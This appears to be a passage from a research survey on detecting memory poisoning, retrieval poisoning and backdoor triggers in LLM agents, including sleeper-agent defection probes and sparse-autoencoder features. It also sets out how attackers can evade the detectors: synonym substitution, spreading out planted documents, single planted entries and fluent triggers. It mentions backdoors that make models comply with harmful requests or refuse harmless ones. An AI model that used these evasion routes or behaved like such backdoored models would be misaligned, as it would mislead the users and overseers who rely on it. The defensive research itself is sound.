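MEMSAD's detection rate for MINJA depends heavily on the set-up. Gowda reports 0.80 and 1.00 in other experiments with different sets of planted entries and different calibration. Lowering the threshold to $\kappa=1$ also helps. In a store of 200 entries, it caught every MINJA entry and 80% of InjecMEM's, but it rejected 10% of harmless entries.

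The false positive rate of zero depends on calibrating with the right queries. When Gowda varied the calibration queries, MEMSAD flagged 9% to 14% of harmless entries if the queries came from the store's own subject area, 37% if half of them did, and over 95% if they were random. The AUROC for MINJA and InjecMEM stayed the same throughout, so the detector ranked entries equally well but the threshold was wrong. An assistant whose user changes jobs would need a new threshold, and perhaps a new sample of harmless entries to set it.

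Catching only some of the planted entries may not help much when agents share a memory. Gowda simulated 20 such agents that sometimes saved poisoned text again after retrieving it, starting from five MINJA-style entries. With MEMSAD at $\kappa=2$, some of the first five entries got through, so the poison reached every agent and spread as fast as with no defence. At $\kappa=1$, it did not spread.

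### The watermark behind the perfect score

The combined defence's perfect detection comes mostly from the watermark. The defender divides the alphabet, or a language model's vocabulary, into a favoured "green" part and the rest. Software that writes legitimate entries uses green characters or tokens more often than chance would. To check an entry of length $n$ with $g$ green items, the defender computes

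$$z=\frac{g-\gamma n}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the share expected without a watermark. Gowda uses $\gamma=0.45$ for characters and rejects entries with $z$ below 1.5. In an entry of 100 characters, chance would give about 45 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 5. A legitimate entry with 60 has a $z$ of about 3 and passes. A planted entry with 46 has a $z$ of about 0.2, so the store rejects it.

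Without the watermark, the combined detection rate would fall to at most 47% for MINJA and 80% for InjecMEM, even if MEMSAD and the probe questions caught entirely different entries. Gowda credits the perfect MINJA result to MEMSAD because MINJA's entries are saved automatically and so bypass the watermark. That doesn't fit the separate results, in which MEMSAD caught 40% of MINJA entries and the watermark caught all of them. The combined false positive rate also can't be right unless it was rounded down, because the probe questions alone flag 1% of harmless entries.

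The probe check alone is enough against the simplified AgentPoison. It rejects any entry whose average similarity to the 16 probe questions is above 0.19. But Gowda chose that threshold using centroid passages, the same kind of text as the planted entries in the test. AgentPoison entries built to lie far from ordinary queries might pass both the probe check and MEMSAD, leaving only the watermark to detect them.

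A watermark would stop an attacker who has the direct write access that Chen and colleagues assume but doesn't know the pattern. It offers no protection if the agent saves the planted text, as in Wang and colleagues' attack, because the agent's software would mark it as legitimate. The refund shop has the same weakness, because an attacker who submits a message through the usual form gets a properly marked case. The shop would also have to change the wording of customers' messages to add the watermark, which it may not want to do if it relies on them as evidence. If the store draws on Wikipedia, most legitimate entries will have no watermark.

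### Rewording with synonyms

The coupling theorem covers continuous movements of an embedding, but real attackers change words, which moves the embedding in jumps. Gowda tested an attacker who knows MEMSAD's settings and replaces words with synonyms to lower the score while keeping the entry among the retrieved results. The substitutions evaded detection in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack, with no loss of retrieval success. They hardly moved the embeddings, lowering similarity by 0.01 or 0.02.

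This result is strange because if a synonym hardly changes an entry's embedding, it hardly changes MEMSAD's score either. It could lower the score from 0.51 to 0.50, but not from 0.78 to 0.50. With plain queries, MEMSAD missed every AgentPoison entry even before any rewording, so some of the "evasions" may be entries it would have accepted anyway.

Another of Gowda's experiments supports this explanation. With triggered queries on the list, MEMSAD still caught every AgentPoison entry and 80% of the MINJA entries after the synonym changes. It caught none of the InjecMEM entries, but it had caught only 20% of them before the changes. Synonym changes can therefore help entries near the threshold avoid detection, but the 80% to 100% figure probably exaggerates the effect. Adding a check for unusual character patterns raised detection of the reworded InjecMEM entries from zero to 40%.

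### Finding the words that carry the similarity

A check that runs after retrieval can use the triggered query itself, so it doesn't depend on the query history. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents GMTP, a method that finds the words in a retrieved document that make it similar to the query, then tests whether those words are plausible in context.

The encoder represents each token $t$ of a document $d$ by a vector $e_t$ before it processes the text. GMTP measures how strongly a small change to that vector would affect the document's similarity to the query $q$:

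$$g_t=\big\lVert\nabla_{e_t}\,\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(d)\big)\big\rVert$$

GMTP keeps up to ten tokens with the largest values and hides them one at a time. For each hidden token, BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, gives the probability of the original token. GMTP averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the average is too low.

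Kim and colleagues set the limit at a tenth of the average for the documents relevant to 1,000 questions drawn at random from the training data. For Natural Questions and the encoder DPR, that average was 0.225, so the limit is 0.0225. If an attacker adds five garbled tokens to a document and BERT gives each a probability of 0.0001, their average is far below the limit, and GMTP removes the document.

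Of the three attacks tested, PoisonedRAG has no trigger. Phantom and AdvDecoding plant documents that the retriever should return when a query contains a fixed trigger, in this case an ordinary product name. Phantom's optimiser adds gibberish to its documents. AdvDecoding uses a language model to propose words and keeps those that are natural and similar to the triggered queries. The ranges below cover three datasets and two encoders.

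| Attack | Retrieved planted documents removed by a perplexity filter | Removed by GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99.6%–100% | 98.7%–100% |
| Phantom | 100% | 100% |
| AdvDecoding | 2.1%–86.7% | 96.7%–100% |

AdvDecoding is the most relevant of the three, because its planted text is both optimised and fairly fluent. GMTP caught nearly all of it, while a perplexity filter often missed it. Kim and colleagues suggest that even a natural-sounding document must contain a few improbable words to be similar enough to the query. GMTP tests these words individually, whereas a score for the whole text averages them with the rest.

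The percentages overstate the breadth of the evidence, because Kim and colleagues made only five planted documents for each trigger attack and many queries retrieved the same ones. Their published AdvDecoding example is readable but odd, with false claims about the product and a film director. BERT would assign a low probability to some of its words even if nobody had optimised them.

GMTP also removes useful documents. Kim and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 5% or less, but even without an attack, GMTP lowered retrieval quality for the encoder Contriever on MS MARCO, a set of web-search questions. Its nDCG score, which is higher when relevant documents rank near the top, fell from 0.515 to 0.386. A drop of a quarter suggests that many of the wrongly removed documents were relevant, perhaps because a rare name or technical term can both answer a question and be hard to guess.

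### GMTP and fluent triggers

None of these tests included AgentPoison or any other attack that puts an optimised trigger in the query. GMTP's first step should select the trigger's tokens in such an attack, because the planted entry and the triggered query share them.

The second step is less certain. AgentPoison's perplexity limit allows a few improbable tokens, so GMTP might catch a trigger that a whole-text filter passes. A trigger whose tokens are all plausible would get through. If BERT gives five trigger tokens probabilities of 0.03, 0.05, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.07, the average is 0.05, more than twice the limit in the example. When one word of a fluent phrase is hidden, the other words may also make it easy to guess.

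Short triggers are also harder for GMTP to detect, because it averages five probabilities and some AgentPoison triggers are only two tokens long. If two very unlikely tokens each have a probability of 0.0001 and three ordinary ones have probabilities of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, the average is 0.036, which also passes. Kim and colleagues saw a similar weakness in PoisonedRAG documents. When they optimised only one token of each document, GMTP removed 50% to 70% of the retrieved planted documents, compared with at least 96% when they optimised five.

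Wang and colleagues' triggers look like names. BERT will usually assign a low probability to an unfamiliar name, so GMTP may flag the planted memory, but it may also flag a harmless memory that names the user's new dentist. An attacker who expected GMTP could add BERT's probabilities to the search, which none of the three tested attacks did.

### Looking for tight groups in the store

Several entries planted for the same trigger should form a tight group in the store. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such groups before anyone queries the store. The method links each document to its ten nearest neighbours, keeps only links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and flags any set of at least three documents that are all linked to one another.

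If links have an average similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the threshold is 0.90. CleanBase flags three planted entries with similarities of 0.97 to one another because they form a triangle, but it doesn't flag two such entries because they have only a single link between them.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six document collections. It missed an average of 5.7% of PoisonedRAG documents when a language model had written them, and 34.2% when an optimiser had also adjusted each one to match its question. The optimiser's objective did not include keeping the documents similar to one another. For Phantom, the only attack in the study with a trigger, CleanBase missed an average of 16.5% of documents, with a range of 0.4% to 34.4% across collections.

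False positives averaged about 2%. In the Natural Questions collection of 2.68 million documents, a rate of 1.8% would remove about 48,000 harmless ones. Removing them barely affected answers in the tests, because other documents usually contained the same facts. A medical agent with 700 patient cases has far fewer records to make up for any that are removed.

*SeCon-RAG* (2025) uses the same kind of evidence in a filter that clusters the whole store and removes documents packed too tightly around a cluster's centre. The filter relies on planted documents sharing phrases or a template. Planted AgentPoison entries share at least the trigger, but genuine refund cases that all begin with the same form letter also share text, so the filter could remove them too.

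### Looking for groups among the search results

A defender can also search for groups after retrieval, when there are only a few documents to compare. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) retrieves ten documents instead of five and removes near-duplicates. It sorts the rest into clusters and scores each cluster of three or more documents, with higher scores for clusters that are large, tight and close to the query. It then deletes the highest-scoring cluster.

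This worked well on poisoned documents without a trigger. For 862 of 900 attacked queries, all the retrieved planted documents fell into one cluster. With five planted documents per question, GuardRAG removed 87% to 100% of them, and the attacker's answer appeared in 0.8% to 16.2% of responses, averaged over six language models. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports similar success with another clustering method, which detected 94% of planted passages when there were 20 of them. It also acknowledges that planted passages are not guaranteed to form dense clusters.

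Genuine documents that agree with one another form clusters too. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, which asked what county a Pennsylvania town belongs to, GuardRAG put five false passages and four true ones in the same cluster and deleted all nine. The model still gave the right county, presumably from its training, but a refund agent can't get the shop's past decisions from its training. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, GuardRAG deleted over a third of the harmless documents, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% without the paraphrases.

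Attackers can also spread their documents out. An attacker with full knowledge of GuardRAG reduced the share of planted documents that GuardRAG removed to 72% and got the chosen answer 23% of the time. CleanBase did much worse in a similar test, missing 96.1% of the PoisonedRAG documents that Jin and colleagues had optimised to stay close to the question but far from one another. Spreading the documents out also weakened the attack, whose success rate with no defence fell from 48.8% to 38.7%. CleanBase reduced it only slightly further, to 37.3%.

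Spreading out the planted entries to avoid detection might weaken the attack more when the trigger is optimised. Planted AgentPoison entries are close together because they are all close to the triggered queries, and an entry that moves away from the group also moves away from those queries. But it is easier for the attacker to plant fewer entries.

### One planted entry or one triggered query

Neither CleanBase nor GuardRAG can flag a group of fewer than three entries. AgentPoison and Wang and colleagues' attack on agent memory often work with a single planted entry, which leaves no cluster for a cluster detector to find.

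GuardRAG's removal of near-duplicates could also prevent it from detecting several planted entries. It keeps one document from any pair with a similarity of at least 0.98. If the trigger makes the planted entries that similar, GuardRAG would reduce them to one and then overlook it because it is alone, so that entry would still reach the model. Whether this happens depends on GuardRAG's encoder, which may differ from the agent's. Neither Jiao and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues tested AgentPoison.

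A single planted entry can still lie far from other entries, so a defender could look for outliers instead of groups. Gowda tried two standard methods on the simplified AgentPoison. One measures an entry's distance from its ten nearest neighbours in a harmless sample. The other, Mahalanobis distance, measures its distance from the average harmless embedding, adjusted for how much harmless embeddings vary in each direction. Their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.42, no better than guessing. At its chosen threshold, Mahalanobis distance flagged all the planted entries but also 96% of the harmless ones.

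Gowda's explanation is that an agent's memories are so varied that many harmless ones look like outliers. This would be a problem for any outlier detector. However, the simplified attack was not designed to move its entries away from ordinary text, so the test may underestimate how well these methods would find real AgentPoison entries.

Incoming queries present the same difficulty. Triggered queries have similar embeddings, but an attacker who wants one refund sends only one. If the attacker returns every week, the shop's log will slowly accumulate messages about different products with almost the same embedding, and a search of the log could find them. The search would also find groups of genuine messages, such as two hundred complaints sent on the day of a courier strike. Those complaints are all about the same thing, so a reviewer could tell the two groups apart by reading a few messages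 from each.

In the closest experiment, Xu and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures on a backdoored encoder. Their results don't show how many triggered queries a defender would need to collect to detect an optimised trigger.

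## Detecting triggers from a model's activations and attention

A language model computes its output from its activations, so a trigger that changes the output must also change some activations, even if it reads like ordinary text. A defender who runs the model can look for that change without knowing the trigger's wording. But any new wording changes the activations, so the defender has to distinguish a trigger's effect from that of harmless changes, such as a different order number or a politer greeting.

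Most detectors of this kind read the residual stream, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that the model keeps for each token. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. Other detectors, including Microsoft's model scanner, read the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

In a weight backdoor, training has linked the trigger to the attacker's behaviour, and that link may be visible in the model's activations. Neither a store backdoor nor a poisoned document without a trigger creates such a link in the language model. Nearly all the evidence on retrieval comes from poisoned documents without triggers.

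### Signs of a poisoned document

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, collected activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt, where the model begins to compute its answer. They did this both when the model had retrieved genuine text and answered correctly, and when it had retrieved planted text and given the attacker's answer.

They then trained a neural network to place cases of the same kind close together. Each training step takes a case $a$, another case $p$ of the same kind and a case $n$ of the other kind, and computes

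$$L=\max\big(D(a,p)-D(a,n)+m,\;0\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the network's outputs and $m$ is a margin. With a margin of 1, distances of 4 to the same kind and 3 to the other give a loss of 2. Once training has changed them to 2 and 5, the loss is zero. To judge a new answer, the detector finds the nearest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

Across five language models and three collections of questions, RevPRAG detected 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones. It did about as well with one planted text per question as with five.

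The comparison was easy, though, because it left out failed attacks and ordinary mistakes, both of which a working system would produce. One rival method used RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the retrieved text without using any activations. It caught 94.6% to 97.7% of attacks and flagged 1.8% to 7.0% of harmless cases. Much of the difference between the two groups was therefore visible in the retrieved text.

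RevPRAG did much worse in *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026), with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75. The paper tested it on questions that need facts from several documents, replaced two of the five retrieved documents with planted ones, and kept the failed attacks in the test.

Ren and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 gave its poisoned answers with more confidence than its clean ones, as measured by a higher average token probability and less variation over ten attempts. A defence that flags low-confidence answers may therefore miss the poisoned ones. Perplexity filtering is a similar defence, but it checks the planted text rather than the model's answer.

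Their detector, D-SCAN, looks at how the answer's attention is divided among the retrieved documents. It adds up the attention that the answer's tokens give to each document and divides by the document's length. Scaling the results to sum to 1 gives each document a share $w_k$, and the entropy of the shares is

$$H=-\sum_k w_k\ln w_k$$

If five documents each receive 0.2 of the attention, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If two planted documents receive 0.4 each and the other three split the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy falls to 1.27. If one document receives 0.8 and the other four receive 0.05 each, it falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues call this drop in entropy "attention collapse".

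D-SCAN feeds several such measures, for documents and for single tokens, into a linear classifier trained on labelled clean and poisoned cases. On three sets of questions, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.93 with ten generated answers per question and 0.80 to 0.88 with one, which is the relevant range for an agent that acts on its first answer. D-SCAN still worked when the model resisted the planted text, so it can detect an attack that has not yet succeeded.

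All three sets contain questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, so the model's attention is spread across those documents when it gives a clean answer. If one document holds the whole answer, attention may concentrate there even without an attack. For example, D-SCAN's threshold might not suit a refund request that closely matches one past case.

Both detectors learn from labelled attacks. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) attempts detection without labelled attacks. For each question, Llama 3.1 summarises up to ten different sets of trusted documents. The method records the last layer's activations, an embedding of each summary and a measure of the model's uncertainty. The model then summarises the suspect documents, and the method tests whether any of the three measurements is an outlier.

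The test flagged 2,010 (80.5%) of 2,496 document sets that contained at least one PoisonedRAG text, without requiring information about which question the attacker had targeted. The uncertainty measure alone flagged all 2,010 sets, and the activations flagged 1,950 of them, so reading the activations added no detections. A defender can compute the uncertainty from the model's output probabilities, which some remote services provide.

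Levi did not measure false alarms, which may be common for the activations. The method measures how far each set lies from the average of the trusted sets. Each trusted set has pulled that average towards itself, so a new harmless set will lie further away. With ten independent trusted sets, it will lie about 11% further away than they do. In lists of thousands of numbers, such distances often vary very little, so 11% could be enough to make a harmless set an outlier.

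Levi suggests that contradictions between documents make the model less certain, which seems to conflict with the confident answers that Ren and colleagues saw. The outlier test flags values that are too high or too low, so its results don't resolve this apparent conflict.

### Documents that tell the agent to remember something

A probe for attacks on an agent's memory can work when the attack begins, as the agent reads the attacker's text. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents with hidden instructions that told an assistant to save a false memory about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The false memory takes effect when its subject comes up in a later conversation, even though that conversation contains no trigger.

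Probes were trained on the activations of six open-weight models, averaged at each layer over the tokens of the query. The training data came from only 125 documents, each in a harmless version and two poisoned versions with a hidden instruction in different places. The best of ten kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on five of the models and 0.947 on the sixth. Moving the hidden instruction to another part of the document changed the AUROC by less than 0.005.

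The probes detect the hidden instruction whether or not the model obeys it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.986, although the model did not save the false memory in any of 250 attempts. The probes therefore suit a filter that inspects documents before the agent can store anything. However, the attack reuses one template with different false memories, so the probes may have learned to recognise that template and might do worse on instructions worded differently.

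Attention was a weaker sign. In Qwen-3.6-35B, hidden instructions at the end of a document received 75% more attention when the attack succeeded than when it failed. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave them some attention without following them.

A company that changes models would probably have to retrain its probes. Pulipaka and colleagues applied probes from one model to another and got AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.54 when they used a simple method to match the two models' activations. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible raised the AUROCs to between 0.74 and 0.85.

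The planted refund case contains no instruction to save anything, because the shop files closed cases automatically. These probes would have to detect some other sign in what looks like an ordinary record.

### From defection probes to shared features

A probe has more to detect when the backdoor is in the weights, because training has changed the model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic introduced defection probes for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a cue makes them misbehave. The probe needs no example of the cue. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt it from 50 yes/no questions about the model itself, such as whether its behaviour is malicious. They took the difference between the average activations for well-behaved answers and for misbehaving ones.

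Suppose the activations for each answer were two numbers instead of thousands, averaging (4, 1) for misbehaving answers and (1, 3) for well-behaved ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, −2). The probe then scores a prompt with activations (4, 2) as 3×4 − 2×2 = 8, and one with (1, 2) as 3×1 − 2×2 = −1. The first prompt scores higher because its activations are more like those of the misbehaving answers.

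The newer method starts with a sparse autoencoder. In a model's raw activations, one number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it:

$$\hat h=b+\sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each entry $z_i$ is the strength of one feature, $d_i$ is the direction that the feature adds to the activations, and $b$ is a constant. Mahmoud and colleagues used published autoencoders with about 16,000 to 131,000 features per layer.

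To find the features involved in a backdoor, they ran the same triggered prompts through the backdoored model and its clean original, and measured the average change in each feature:

$$\Delta_i=\text{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Both models read the same text, so comparing a feature's average activation in each removes the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the backdoor training. A feature that responds to the trigger's odd wording might average 4.0 in both models, a change of zero. Another might average 0.2 in the clean model and 3.1 in the backdoored one, a change of 2.9.

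They applied this to three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made it comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it give a fixed, threatening reply. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors.

The five features also influence backdoors that were not used to choose them. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that mislabels film reviews, and by 79% for one that gives unsafe advice to users in a certain country. Suppressing a second feature completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the film-review one. So the backdoors seem to share a few features in different combinations, with no single feature controlling them all.

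For detection, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on features from the harmful-compliance backdoor alone. They then applied it unchanged to other backdoors in the same model, a test they call zero-shot. The averages they publish include the backdoor used for training. Leaving it out gives these AUROCs for the five other fine-tuned backdoors:

| Model | Classifier on sparse features | Defection probe |
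|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The newer method does better on four of the six models and slightly worse on the other two. The comparison slightly favours the newer method, because the published figures use whichever of two kinds of classifier had the higher average on each model, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor couldn't make that choice. The averages also combine very different results for individual backdoors. On Llama, the classifier's AUROC was 0.98 for the password backdoor and 0.29 for the refusal backdoor, where it tended to rank harmless prompts above triggered ones.

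The best single feature scored higher than the classifier on five of the six models, and its averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 across all six. However, a defender would need examples of the attack to find out which feature was best.

Detection failed on the one backdoor that the attackers wrote directly into the weights instead of training in, with an AUROC of 0.523, about the same as guessing. Suppressing one of the shared features still cut that backdoor's success by 42%, so it partly overlaps with the others. The shared features also did not respond strongly to a backdoor in which training on dates and national dishes led the model to favour one country whenever a prompt mentioned a certain year. Features related to that country and its language controlled this backdoor instead.

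The harmless prompts in these tests were the triggered prompts with the trigger deleted. This isolates the trigger's effect, but real users write many harmless prompts that contain equally odd phrases, and the tests did not measure how the classifier responds to those.

### Triggers that use ordinary parts of the model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of models whose makers deliberately built in a harmless backdoor during the original training. After a fixed three-word Latin phrase, the model continues an English text in French or German. As controls, the study uses made-up Latin phrases of the same length that don't change the language.

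They used activation patching, which tests whether a part of a model carries a given piece of information. They ran the model on a text with a fake trigger, replaced one part's activations with those from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French word became. A large rise means the part carries the trigger's signal.

The signal formed within the first 7.5% to 25% of the model's layers, then passed through attention heads, the units within a layer that each direct attention differently. Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most when the model continued a French or German text with no trigger. They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 (three shared heads)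 to 0.43 (six shared heads), while chance would give less than 0.01.

This makes anomaly detection harder. Those heads are also active in ordinary French text, so a detector that has learned the normal range of activations will classify their activity after a trigger as normal. The combination of English text, no request for a translation and active French heads is abnormal. A defender can monitor for such a mismatch, but only after deciding which behaviour to monitor.

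*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect with harmful requests. In backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, adding the trigger moved a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests. A detector that flags unusual activations could therefore be less likely to flag the request with the trigger than without it. To detect the mismatch between the harmful text and its harmless-looking activations, a detector would need to examine both.

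Even a probe for the right behaviour may miss the signal if it reads the wrong layers. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, report from earlier work on the French trigger that ordinary language probes miss the signal in the middle layers, before the last layer turns it into French words.

Sparse autoencoder features can detect a trigger in a model's activations. Antoun and colleagues scored features with F1, which is 1 when a feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else. In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best feature for the French trigger scored 0.946 when triggered text made up 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, and 1.000 when it made up about 1%. In layer 26, the best scores were only 0.296 and 0.868, respectively. The researchers had to know the trigger to choose the feature. A defender looking for an unknown trigger could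 not choose a feature this way or add examples of the trigger to the training data.

A feature that detects the trigger may not cause the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues found many features that detected the trigger well in the outputs of individual attention and feed-forward layers, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. However, switching off selected residual-stream features in layer 15 cut the rate of French output by up to 79 percentage points. An operator can therefore use a feature as an alarm even if switching it off doesn't remove the backdoor.

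### Comparing a suspect model with a public one

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need neither a known trigger nor an exact clean copy. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate only the suspect's normal behaviour. A prompt $x$ then gets a score for how far the two still differ, summed over the layers $l$:

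$$s(x)=\sum_l\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{public}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The method scored and ranked 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. A ranking's quality is 1 if the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first, and about 0.2 to 0.3 if the order is random. The method achieved 0.62 to 0.78 on four backdoors whose triggers are meanings, such as gushing about Harry Potter, rather than fixed words, and 0.40 to 0.85 on four backdoors with fixed triggers.

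The defender can use the ranking without guessing the exact trigger, because prompts on neighbouring subjects also score high. With the Harry Potter backdoor, triggered prompts scored on average 204 standard deviations above a harmless group, and near misses 3.7 above. This makes the method useful for auditing a model, although Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers in the test. The method is harder to judge as a filter for live traffic, because a ranking gives no false positive rate. At 0.40, some unrelated groups must have ranked above the relevant ones.

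An attacker who controls training can also try to keep a trigger's activations close to normal, so any of these detectors may do worse against someone who expects it.

### How far this applies to optimised fluent triggers

None of these studies tested a trigger optimised under a fluency constraint. Gowda tested an embedding detector on a simplified version of AgentPoison, but there is no comparable test for activations or attention. The methods also differ in what the defender must already have.

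| Method | Attacks in the tests | Labelled attacks needed? | Clean reference needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevPRAG | Poisoned documents, no trigger | Yes | No |
| D-SCAN | Poisoned documents, no trigger | Yes | No |
| Levi's outlier test | Poisoned documents, no trigger | No | Trusted documents on the same subject |
| Memory probes | Hidden instructions to save a memory, no trigger | Yes | No |
| Defection probe | Fixed or hand-chosen triggers in the weights | No | No |
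| Shared sparse features | Fixed or hand-chosen triggers in the weights | Yes, for one backdoor | A clean copy, to find the features |
| Activation matching | Fixed and meaning-based triggers in the weights | No | A public model assumed to be clean |

The hidden instructions in *Hidden in Memory* come closest to optimised fluent text. One language model proposed wordings, another explained why they had failed, and the search kept those that most often led to the false memory being saved. The resulting instructions are readable, but they aren't triggers, because nobody has to repeat them in a later query.

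For weight backdoors, there is some reason to expect the methods to carry over. The meaning-based triggers that Haselhorst and colleagues used are ordinary sentences, and their method ranked those backdoors about as well as the ones with fixed triggers, so fluent wording is not an obstacle in itself. The fluent phrases in *TrapVLA* would be a good next test, although robot-control models may well behave differently from chatbots.

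The inference is much weaker for store backdoors. If the refund shop compares its language model with a clean copy, as Mahmoud and colleagues do, it is comparing two identical models. Every feature has the same value in both, so $\Delta_i$ is zero even while the attack is succeeding. Activation matching has the same problem because it is designed to find behaviour that training has hidden in the model, and here there is none.

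### What a planted example should look like inside the model

The refund agent's model is doing ordinary in-context learning, following the pattern of the examples in its prompt. It would do the same with three genuine cases. The closest evidence comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who planted false memories in an agent's memory store. When a later task was related to a false memory and the agent had retrieved it, the six models acted on it 60% to 89% of the time, compared with 6% to 17% for unrelated tasks. Their explanation is that a false memory works best when it resembles useful background, because the model can then follow it while still appearing to serve the user.

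In a model's attention, a planted case should therefore look like a helpful precedent. The model will probably attend closely to it when generating the answer, but it would do the same with a genuine case that matched the message well. If all the retrieved cases are planted, as Chen and colleagues required for a successful retrieval, attention may not collapse onto one case. Three nearly identical cases would each get about a third of the attention, and the entropy would be close to its maximum of ln 3, or 1.10, which D-SCAN could classify as normal.

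A planted case may be detectable if its content is openly harmful. For example, an entry containing an instruction to override the agent's safety checks, like some of Gowda's, could produce activations typical of harmful instructions. A record of a refund, or of a car that stopped when it should have, probably would not produce them.

An experimenter could test whether a probe detects the attack itself by giving the model the same triggered message twice, once with the planted case and once with a genuine case that also ended in a full refund. Both cases should contain an unusual phrase. A probe that can't tell the two apart has learned to recognise refunds, and it would flag honest customers who were owed one.

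The encoder may be a better place for the probe. In a store backdoor, the trigger has most of its effect there, because a few words largely determine how the whole message is encoded. Wang and colleagues saw a sign of this in the encoder's attention, but only for one query. None of the studies here trained a probe on the encoder's activations. Such a probe could test whether this happens with most triggers, and whether a rare product name in an honest complaint has the same effect.

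## Testing behaviour: rewriting the input, probing the model and asking a second model

Customers of a remote service usually can't read a model's activations, but they can change an input and compare the agent's outputs, ask another model to judge a text, or search a log of what the agent did. None of these methods requires the model's weights, so they would suit a shop that rents its refund agent from a supplier.

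### Rewording the query

An optimised trigger depends on its wording, so a defender might have a language model rephrase every message before the agent reads it, ideally removing the trigger while keeping the customer's request. Chen and colleagues tested this on AgentPoison, rewording only the trigger in one test and the whole query in another. Each cell below gives the retrieval success rate, which counts only retrievals where every entry was planted, followed by the end-to-end success rate. The figures without rewording come from GPT-3.5 and one type of encoder.

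| Agent | No rewording | Trigger reworded | Whole query reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 80.0%, 56.8% | 66.0%, 49.7% | 78.4%, 50.0% |
| Question answering | 65.5%, 58.6% | 88.0%, 58.1% | 94.4%, 62.0% |
| Health records | 98.9%, 58.3% | 85.1%, 50.0% | 34.0%, 17.0% |

Rewording the whole query hardly protected the driving agent. The question-answering agent even appears to do worse with the defence, but its retrieval rate in that test, 94.4%, is far above the 58% to 67% in Chen and colleagues' main results. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of planted entries. The 62.0% therefore shows that the attack still works after rewording, but not how much rewording weakened it.

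A trigger survives paraphrasing if it has a meaning and the paraphrase keeps it, because encoders are trained to give similar embeddings to texts that mean the same thing. The reworded query then stays in the same part of the embedding space. In the earlier example with angles, a triggered message lay at 100°, the planted entry at 104° and the nearest genuine case at 40°. The planted entry ranks first for any message above 72°, halfway between the two entries. If a paraphrase moves the message to 80°, the planted entry still ranks first, with a similarity of 0.91 against 0.77 for the genuine case. A paraphrase that drops the trigger returns the message to about 20°, where its similarity to the planted entry is 0.10.

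GCG's triggers are mostly code fragments and stray punctuation, so they have little meaning for rewording to preserve. On the driving agent, rewording cut their end-to-end rate from 37.8% to 13.2%. The rate for BadChain's odd but grammatical phrases fell only from 44.0% to 36.9%.

The health-record trigger was a pair of unrelated words. A language model that rewords only those two words must produce something with a related meaning, but when it rewords a whole request it can leave them out. That would explain why only rewording the whole request stopped most of the attack. It would also mean that fluency helps a trigger both get past perplexity filters and look like part of the request.

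Typing errors weakened the attack on the driving agent more than paraphrasing did. Inserting three random letters into the trigger lowered retrieval of planted entries to 46.9%, because the extra letters can change several tokens at once. The other two agents still retrieved only planted entries for 85% and 90% of queries, so deliberate misspelling is not a general defence.

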